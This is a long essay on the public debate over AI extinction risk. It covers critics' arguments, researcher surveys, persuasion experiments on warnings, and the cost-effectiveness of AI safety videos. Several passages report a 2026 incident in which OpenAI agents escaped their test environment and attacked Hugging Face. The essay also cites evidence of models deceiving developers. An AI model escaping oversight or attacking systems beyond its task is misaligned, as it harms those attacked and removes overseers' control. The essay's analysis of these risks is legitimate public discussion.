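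Trump's own argument shows how little motives settle. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and took the fact that AI leaders had done so as a sign that something was amiss. But people usually give more weight to a statement that could cost the speaker money. Andreessen would answer that regulation protects large companies instead of ruining them. That is a better reason for suspicion, but it contradicts Trump's premise. Who is right depends on the rule. A costly licence might help OpenAI against smaller rivals, but a halt to training would hurt OpenAI too.

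The word "hoax" also implies that the people giving the warnings don't believe them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, says he and his colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, has since published with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts, so they are not a representative sample. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the company pays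 her. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders believe the warnings, but people often sincerely believe things that are wrong.

House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a softer reading of "hoax", saying Trump meant only that we will not all be dead in ten years. Several critics have argued for a similar view of the danger on technical grounds. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction or survival this way in time to learn from the result, so both sides have to rely on smaller claims that people can check, such as whether models deceive their developers.

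Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts a common scenario in which an AI system makes a deadly virus. He says the attempt would probably fail, as attempts to design drugs often do, because it is so hard to get the sequence, temperature and order of steps right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project can easily imagine a much cleverer system tricking a person into doing the laboratory work, and Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory. Xing has the better evidence about today's biology. Larsen and Soares rely on abilities that no system has yet shown, so their argument is hard to confirm or refute.

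### What AI researchers say

Both sides cite surveys of AI researchers, but they quote very different numbers. In April 2026 Nature published Elizabeth Gibney's article *AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?*, and critics of the warnings seized on a figure of 3% from the survey behind it. People who take the danger seriously more often quote a 5% or 10% chance of extinction. The researchers were answering different questions, so the figures do not conflict.

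| Survey | What researchers had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University College London (UCL), June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words | 3.4% of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The probability of extinction or a permanent, severe loss of power | Median 10%, mean 18% |

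In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the UCL team of O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online to take part and analysed 4,260 replies. No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common, at only 10.6%, and slightly more people named hype (5.1%) than existential risk. The coders counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. Some of those people probably had dangers similar to existential risk in mind, but the figures for the two categories can't be added together because one answer could fall into several categories.

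A person's top worry is a poor guide to everything they worry about. A researcher could name misinformation as her main worry and still put the chance of extinction at 5%. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave the researchers they surveyed a list of possible harms, the use of data without consent was one of the three they chose most often, yet only 4.0% named privacy in answer to the open question. Ananya Karanam, who coded most of the answers, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", although her subtitle is "Our survey suggests not".

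Critics of the warnings have better evidence elsewhere in the survey. About 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (a system about as capable as people across most mental work). That supports Zitron's doubts about language models, although researchers might invent other methods.

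AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers directly for probabilities. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered the version shown in the table for 2023. The question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent could give 5% while expecting people to survive under the control of machines. Headlines about a 5% chance of extinction leave out disempowerment. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers.

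Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought the results leaned towards alarm, and that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other groups linked to effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that she paid participants so that people who weren't already worried would also reply. About 15% of those invited took part in 2023, compared with roughly 4% in the UCL survey. Researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

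That last result is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the number. It also suggests that many people may have picked 5% as a small, round figure without much reasoning. Grace herself regards the answers as rough guesses, useful mainly because they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, reports that experts' answers can change substantially when a question is framed differently.

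The December 2024 results did not come out until September 2026. The median had apparently doubled to 10%, but the rise may be smaller than it looks, because one of three similar questions in 2023 had already produced a median of 10% and only about a tenth of those invited replied in 2024. The spread of answers is more informative. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers put the probability at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

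Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from known physics, but people forecasting extinction by AI have neither past cases nor an established theory to work from. This is a strong objection to treating a figure like 10% as a measurement. It doesn't show that the true risk is near zero, because a confident low estimate would need good evidence as much as a high one would.

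The numbers can also mislead people outside the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that "10%" inside a lab may mean little more than great uncertainty, while the public hears something like an aircraft maker announcing that one new plane in ten will crash. Researchers could reduce this confusion by saying how they reached a number, but the comparison isn't unfair to them, since an engineer who couldn't rule out a 10% chance of a crash would keep the plane on the ground.

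*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This is evidence that campaigners aren't the only people who want restraint. It doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is, since they might want a slowdown because of worries about jobs or fraud.

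### After the agents' attack

The July attack on Hugging Face is most relevant to whether the danger is real. A developer has now lost control of its agents, and 700 agents attacking another company together are hard to describe as mere autocomplete. The attack was still far from causing extinction. The International AI Safety Report, published earlier in 2026, concluded that current systems could not make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to switch them off. The agents showed some of this behaviour on a small scale, which should raise anyone's estimate of the danger a little.

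The attack also weakens the complaint that extinction warnings distract from present harms. It harmed a company and was an example of the loss of control that people fear, so legislators who investigate it are working on both problems. Bender and Gebru could fairly reply, much as Zitron did, that the remedy is to hold OpenAI responsible. Many people who fear extinction would support that too.

The companies' calls for restraint are some evidence of their motives, but weaker evidence than either side claims. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged AI companies to slow down in September and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. A chief executive who only wanted to advertise would probably choose a message less likely to bring in regulators. But asking everyone to slow down requires little sacrifice until somebody does it, and Irving points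 out that the companies could stop on their own.

Most of the critics who responded to these events kept their view. Trump and Sacks dismissed the warnings after the attack became public, and Khlaaf still considered them unscientific. On Bartlett's show, Zitron and McAfee accepted the facts of the attack but still thought extinction very unlikely. Bender and Gebru wrote their reply before the attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor did their essays, so these texts don't show whether the attack changed the critics' minds.

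Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on keeping AI under human control, has become more worried. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But he had already taken the danger seriously for years, so this is not a case of a sceptic changing his mind.

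## Does a warning change minds, and which warning works best?

Campaigners and their critics disagree partly about how audiences react to warnings, and researchers can test that. Soares thinks blunt talk of extinction wins people over, Trippenbach and colleagues expect more from messages about jobs and children, and Bender and Gebru fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm companies are already doing. Researchers have tested articles, headlines, videos and a live talk. On average, people come away somewhat more worried, but in the two studies that counted how many people changed their estimate of the danger, more than six in ten gave the same estimate as before.

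### What random assignment adds

The simplest test is a before-and-after study, in which a researcher asks people how likely an AI catastrophe is, shows them a video and asks again. If the average answer rises, the video may be the reason, but people change their answers for other reasons too. Some may think harder about an unfamiliar question the second time, and others may give the answer they think the researcher wants.

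In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to see either the warning or something else, then compares the groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that estimates of AI risk rise by 7 points among people who watched a warning about AI and by 3 points among people who watched a film about bridges. Taking part seems to raise estimates by 3 points, so the warning added about 4. If the researcher had surveyed only the first group, before and after the warning, all 7 points would have appeared to come from the warning.

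Random assignment also stops people from choosing their own group. People who choose to watch a documentary about AI were probably more worried about it to begin with, but random assignment spreads worried people roughly evenly across large groups. It doesn't make the participants representative of a whole country, and people who have just read a warning can still guess its purpose.

### How far one warning moves people

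Three before-and-after studies asked people to estimate the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. In two of them, the question also covered AI taking away much of humanity's power. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the earliest study, which Alexia Georgiadis carried out for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know about such dangers. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts describes a 2024 survey that it calls "small and scrappy". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a talk that Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026.

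| Study | Participants | Message | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | 500 American and Dutch adults | One news article or video | Rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| AI Impacts | About 500 Americans | One short written argument | Rose by about 1.3 points |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people who came to the talk | About an hour of talk, discussion and questions | Rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |

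Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each, each using a different item, such as a CNN report, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie or a newspaper article. The average estimate of the risk rose by half, which is a lot for one sitting. But everyone saw a warning, so we can't tell how far estimates would have risen without one. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, but only three of the ten items were videos, so one unusually good clip could account for much of the gap.

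Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events that might cause human extinction. After the message, about 40% moved AI up their list or added it, as one would expect from people who had just watched or read something about AI. She recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. In a comment on Otto's summary, Peter Wildeford warns that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated. The study is reasonable early evidence that a warning can immediately raise people's estimates, but the message alone probably caused less than the full 6.8-point rise.

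In AI Impacts' survey, each person read one of eleven texts, all introduced as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Ten were, but the eleventh said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. The music text raised people's estimates of the risk more than two of the real arguments did, and only two texts were rated more compelling. Some people were apparently responding to the introduction, or just giving a slightly different number the second time.

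The answer format also affected the results. People using a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People using buttons that offered ranges such as "5–25%" gave lower estimates from the start. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. An average rise of 1.3 points in such a survey is hard to distinguish from noise.

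The Harvard audience was already alarmed. People who came on a weekday evening to hear Soares, an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% before he spoke, although their estimates assumed that companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards. Of the 89 people who answered both questionnaires, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

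People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This fits the idea that a warning most affects people who haven't heard it before, but the groups are tiny, and only one of the 89 participants had heard nothing at all. Participants also chose from seven ranges, so moving one range in the middle of the scale counts as a change of 20 points.

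Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves, and they acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered the first questionnaire but not the second. If the talk annoyed or bored some of those 40, the reported average would be too high. The event shows what a good speaker can do with an interested audience, which is very different from the general public.

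A frightening text can also change people's opinion of AI without clearly changing how much they fear the danger it describes. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 100 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic dangers, including a passage suggesting that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The researchers kept the 97 readers who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. Afterwards, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith that testing could make AI safe. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, and suggested little or no change in their views on AI replacing workers.

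Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the same data. For AI's effect on society the factor was 147,324, so the answers were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. Opinions almost certainly changed, but the factor doesn't measure by how much. For safety testing the factor was about 37. This result is less certain than it looks, because people answered different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the second set may simply have led to gloomier answers. Four other groups had read neutral texts about AI and answered the same questions. Comparing the groups would have shown whether the change in questions explained the result, but Hou and colleagues judged the frightening texts only by the change within the group that read them.

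A larger experiment provides better evidence, although it wasn't about extinction. In May 2024, American researchers gave 3,165 people a one-sentence definition of AI and randomly assigned some of them to also read a mock news article of about 400 words. The article covered either AI's benefits or its dangers in areas such as jobs, health care and schools. The articles changed people's beliefs about what AI would do and their support for developing it. Longer messages seem to have more effect. In an earlier American experiment that used a single sentence, 55% of people who read about AI's dangers supported its development, compared with 58% of those who read neither praise nor warning. Both experiments measured opinion straight after the message, when its effect is probably strongest.

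### How long the effect lasts

Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) describes a test on his former blog, Slate Star Codex, in which about 3,000 readers each read one of five essays. The last digit of their birth date decided which one, a method nearly as good as a random draw. Four essays argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander followed up with the participants a month later.

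On average, concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. The four essays on AI differed from the placebo by more than chance would explain, but the differences among the four were small enough to be chance. After a month, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and readers of all four essays were still more concerned than the placebo group. Alexander called the effect of persuasion "modest but useful", which seems about right.

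His readers were an unusual group to test because only about 2% had never heard of the debate over AI risk and 60% knew it fairly well. The 38% who knew only a little about it moved by 0.8 points, somewhat more than the average, though he thought the difference might be chance. He had written one of the essays himself, but he removed the bylines from all of them, and only about one reader in ten was fairly sure who had written theirs.

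Dropout is a bigger problem. According to a reader who commented on the results, 3,627 people answered the first questionnaire and 2,347 answered the follow-up. If the AI essays annoyed some sceptics enough that they skipped the follow-up, while the placebo annoyed nobody, the lasting effect would look too large. Another reader suspected that people had raised their answers partly out of politeness to a writer they liked. Alexander had tried to limit this by asking only half of them for a rating beforehand, so that the rest had no earlier number to raise. Both halves gave similar results, but that doesn't rule out politeness, because people could still give a higher rating to be polite without having given an earlier one.

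Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, so half to two-thirds after a month is a fair guess for a long text read to the end. It is probably too high for a one-minute clip. The test is also ten years old, and few of its readers would have come across another argument about AI in the following month unless they looked for one. Anyone who sees a warning today will soon see more news about AI, which could sustain the worry or displace it.

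### Whether extinction pushes out other worries

The best experiments on AI warnings test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi published their predictions in advance, so they couldn't claim afterwards to have expected whatever they found.

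They assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts differed in subject but not in tone. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various kinds of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how great its impact would be. If reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms, the group that did so should have rated those harms lower than the group that read nothing.

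| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of the extinction headlines |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 (uncertain) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 (uncertain) |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 (no clear effect) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 (uncertain) |
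| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 (no clear effect) |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 (no clear effect) |

Results marked "uncertain" were significant only before Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none were true, three or four would be expected to appear significant at the usual one-in-twenty threshold. The results for existential harm on the five-point scale remained significant after the correction. Five headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe.

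Nearly all the ratings of immediate harm rose or stayed about the same. The exception was its perceived impact, which fell by 0.42 in the second experiment, a drop that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment had more participants and found no such drop. But half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so there may be a small effect in Britain. Even so, the perceived likelihood of immediate harm rose in the second experiment, which isn't what the complaint predicts. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

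A reader who hears about extinction probably doesn't stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes words the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

A rating scale misses much of what the critics mean by distraction, because participants could give every danger a ten. Editors and parliamentary committees have limited space and time, so attention to superintelligence can leave less for biased software. To test the complaint there, researchers would have to find out whether coverage of extinction replaced stories about present harms or added to them, and what committees dropped to make room for it. The experiments also lasted only a few minutes, while Bender and Gebru are worried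 about years of coverage.

### Jobs, children or extinction

Even if a warning about one danger doesn't reduce concern about another, a flyer or a short video has room for only one or two. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which dangers would be most likely to make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online and weighted the answers by sex, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They name no outside funder, and their own organisations ran the test. Seismic and its partners had some interest in the result because they were already arguing for a focus on everyday harms.

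They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested these with maxdiff, the method Blue Rose used to rank political issues. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, and picked the messages most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

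Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children second, while those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The messages about children were also the most consistent, with all three doing well. Older people, including many whose own children had grown up, responded most strongly to jobs and children, and people without children ranked the theme of children second. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than how it is written.

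Their results on mental health make that less certain. One of the three messages, in which someone describes an AI therapist that made them doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Existential risk also had just three messages. They may have been poor examples, though a theme that does badly in nearly every group probably has a real disadvantage.

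Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, mental health or existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Such weapons aren't an everyday harm, so people don't seem to reject every message about mass death. They may find it easier to picture a terrorist with a virus than a superintelligence with strange aims. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that current fears about global security also helped.

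A maxdiff ranks messages against one another, so it can't show how well any of them works. One of the 18 messages had to come first even if none would have persuaded anyone to write to their senator. To measure how well the messages work, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that saw no message. They also asked people what would make them act, which people are not very good at predicting.

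In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried combining the dangers of AI rather than choosing one. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to scripts about AI. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which sentences they like, then discuss what they heard. The firm was looking for a message in favour of safety rules, and reports that it found one that works with all four groups. It doesn't name a client or give the number of participants or their scores.

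The script starts with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It moves on to the attack on Hugging Face, then to catastrophes that might follow, and ends with specific rules. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found them fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked another company. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The talk of catastrophe had sounded like fearmongering in July, but now it seemed plausible.

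The firm also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, because AI users didn't think this was happening to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, and without a comparison group or published scores, nobody outside the firm can judge how much the attack contributed. But the result fits the argument that people find an abstract danger easier to imagine once something like it has happened. Participants still mentioned films, including *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but after hearing about the attack they used them to describe something real.

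Both tests support starting with everyday harms, but they disagree about what should come next. The October results could be read as a reason to leave catastrophe out altogether, whereas Engagious found that people would listen to warnings about catastrophe after hearing about a real incident. The October test took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its messages about existential risk could not include such an example, and a repeat today might give a different ranking.

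Some organisations advise against a tone of doom whatever the danger. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories about inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. The institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) bases this advice on interviews, group discussions and experiments with 8,255 American adults. That is a much larger sample than Seismic's, but the institute wanted people to understand that AI's social effects, such as bias, depend on human choices. A message that achieves this may not make anyone fear superintelligence. Campaigners who warn of extinction can still use the advice to avoid presenting harm as inevitable, since fatalism is a problem for them too.

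### Messengers and counterarguments

Campaigners often point out that leading experts are worried, but this was the least effective of the eleven arguments in AI Impacts' survey. A reader offered a good explanation in the comments. Participants read that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction, but their own estimates averaged 24%. An attentive participant could reasonably conclude that the experts were less worried than she was. If that is what happened, quoting the experts' estimates may reassure the public.

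The executives' failure with conservatives probably has a different cause. The heads of AI companies know their products well, but listeners who distrust them may wonder, as many critics of hype do, whether their warnings are a sales pitch. Engagious did not compare them with other messengers, such as a priest, a general or an engineer who had resigned. An experiment on AI's environmental effects compared scientists with journalists as messengers and found little difference between them.

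People may also credit a famous name for an effect that someone else had. One reader of Otto's summary thought the CNN video did especially well because Stephen Hawking is known as a genius. Another, Jakub Kraus, replied that an article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results, and that most of the video is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary maker who speaks very well. With 50 people per item and no repeats, both explanations are guesses.

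The 2023 statement on extinction compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, either because people care a great deal about the other dangers or because they don't believe AI belongs with them, though its data don't clearly show this happening. The comparison also makes clear that campaigners are talking about mass death rather than unemployment, so dropping it may make their warning less clear.

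Small choices of wording seem to matter less than many critics fear. Hou and colleagues tested whether people think differently about AI after reading that it "thinks" and "makes decisions" than after reading the same information in mechanical terms. They randomly assigned 800 people to one version or the other, in texts about either language models or recommendation systems, and kept the 718 who did well enough on comprehension questions. On 12 of 13 measures, the combined results favoured little or no effect of wording, and the other was inconclusive. This doesn't rule out a slow effect from years of such language, but campaigners should worry more about what information a leaflet contains than about whether it describes AI in human terms.

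Counterarguments can greatly change the effect of a warning. In its first small round, with 40 people, AI Impacts printed objections underneath each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 kept it. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When the group removed the objections, estimates rose slightly on average. Most tests of warnings leave objections out, so they probably overstate the effect of a warning in public, where somebody usually answers it.

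The Harvard audience also heard objections but became more worried anyway. Soares was there to reply to each one, while AI Impacts' readers had nobody to defend the argument. Perhaps an objection weakens a warning most when nobody answers it. The two audiences were too different for this comparison to establish that, but an experiment could, by giving some people the warning alone, others the warning and an objection, and others the warning, the objection and a reply.

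Engagious also played its groups a script in favour of AI, which it reports "contained a wide variety of weak arguments". Participants doubted the promises of miraculous gains in health, food and wealth, and didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or make a good tutor for children. Marc Andreessen might object that his opponents wrote the script. It seems to have contained nothing like McAfee's point that slower AI would mean more deaths on the roads, which is harder to dismiss than a promise of much longer lives. Some conservative men raised a strong objection of their own, that nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

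### Believing a warning and acting on it

Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi show that extinction headlines make people take the danger more seriously, but extinction came last in Seismic's test of what people say would make them act. Both results can be true because a warning can change what people believe without moving them to act. For example, a woman might watch a video about superintelligence, raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to 15%, and do nothing because she can't see how she could help. A message about her son's chatbot might tell her nothing new and still get her to sign a petition that afternoon.

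The Argument's poll found the same gap outside an experiment, since very few of the voters who thought extinction was likely made AI a priority. Conversely, people in Engagious' first round supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The rules included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. A campaign for such rules may not need to convince anyone that humanity could die out, but a campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence almost certainly does, because nobody would give up so much to protect jobs or children from today's chatbots.

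Average scores may also hide the people a movement most needs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a message about jobs persuades 50 people in a thousand to sign a petition but none to do more, while a message about extinction persuades only five, who then volunteer every weekend. The first message would easily win a maxdiff, but PauseAI might reasonably choose the second because it depends on volunteers who recruit other volunteers. Trippenbach and colleagues consider people who respond to such warnings, including themselves, unusual, but a small movement can start with them.

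A better experiment would randomly assign people to watch a video about extinction, a video about jobs or something unrelated, then count how many email a legislator or attend a meeting over the following months. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their measures, though their article concentrates on how people rated the dangers. Counting emails would require a very large sample, because so few people send one after any message. If one person in a thousand sent an email after the first video and two in a thousand did after the second, a study of 1,063 people split into three groups would probably miss the difference.

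## What podcasts, videos and films achieve for their cost

Few people act on any one message, so counting those who do takes a very large study. People who fund AI safety videos have mostly compared how long viewers watch, which is easier to measure. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen made what Abramovitch believes was the first public attempt to work out how much viewing time a dollar buys. Both work with Manifund, a platform through which donors fund AI safety projects, including videos.

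### The viewer-minute method

Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), measures a channel's output in quality-adjusted viewer minutes:

Views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

He then divides the result by the channel's cost. The first three factors give the minutes people spent watching. Abramovitch took views and lengths from YouTube and asked creators for their actual viewing figures. If they sent none, he assumed people watched a third of each video.

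The last three factors are weights that he set himself after watching many of the videos and talking to Chen and others. Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for people with more money, talent or influence. It is normally between 0.1 and 100, with most values between 1 and 10, though he suggests it might reach a billion if the only viewer were the American president. Fidelity covers how important a message is and how well the video conveys it, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. A video scores 0.5 if Abramovitch would trade two minutes of it for one minute of Miles's.

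Alignment measures how relevant the message is to the rater's goals. It runs from 1, for the message the rater most wants to spread, to −1, for its exact opposite. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and cares half as much about a pause, would score a video calling for a pause at 0.5. A PauseAI volunteer would presumably score the same video at 1, so the two could rank the same channels differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

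Costs include a fair wage for people who work unpaid, and Abramovitch subtracts income from advertising and sponsors. *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast hosted by Nathan Labenz, cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000, so subtracting the income triples its minutes per dollar.

### The ranking

Abramovitch found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, after weighting for audience and message. *The Cognitive Revolution* and AI Species, a YouTube channel run by Drew Spartz, were among the best. Abramovitch calculated that a dollar spent on promoting an existing YouTube video or on a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8 minutes before any weighting. He multiplied the Super Bowl figure by three for its mostly American audience, which raised it to 24.

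The weights multiply to 12 for Miles' videos and 0.1 for Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips, so a minute of Miles' videos counted as much as two hours of Trazzi's clips.

The Effective Altruism Forum version of the post, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), drew dozens of comments, many from the creators. Michael Dickens, a reader, used the same data to rank ten channels by views per dollar. He also published scores that combine views with viewing time, and the table's last column is worked back from those scores.

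| Channel | Views per dollar | Unweighted minutes per dollar (average of the ten = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.1 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2.5 |
| AI Species | 35 | 2.5 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.2 |
| *The Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 1.7 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 1.0 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.2 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.4 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.2 |
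| *Doom Debates* | 1 | 0.1 |

Trazzi's clips come first by views and joint last by minutes. Some of the data were also wrong. Trazzi said Abramovitch had underestimated the clips' viewing time and that they achieved 160 minutes per dollar, not 18, which would move them to about the middle of the last column. He also pointed out that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for its whole channel, and that the podcast itself had about 1 million. Abramovitch agreed that he had counted the whole channel and that the margin of error was wide.

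Miles thought his own result was at least twelve times too low. Abramovitch had put his costs at $1 million, but Miles could find only about $300,000 in grants, and the viewing time left out his popular appearances on another channel, Computerphile. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include years of unpaid work. That is consistent with how they treated other creators, but the figure was a rough guess of $100,000 a year for ten years.

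### How much one result can move

*Writing Doom*, a 2024 short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, makes a good worked example. A reader of the post noted that it had 507,000 views, lasted 27 minutes and had won a $20,000 prize, which he used as a stand-in for its cost. If the average viewer watched a third of it:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer minutes

4,563,000 ÷ $20,000 = 228 minutes per dollar

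The reader guessed what share of the film people watched and left out the weights. Trazzi reports that viewers watch about 12% of his most popular podcasts and about 40% of a good 12-minute video, so both shares are plausible for a 27-minute film. The next table combines these shares with two weights that Abramovitch gave, 0.2 for The Inside View and 12 for Miles.

| Share watched | Weight 0.2 | No weighting | Weight 12 |
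|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 16 | 82 | 986 |
| One third | 46 | 228 | 2,738 |
| 40% | 55 | 274 | 3,285 |

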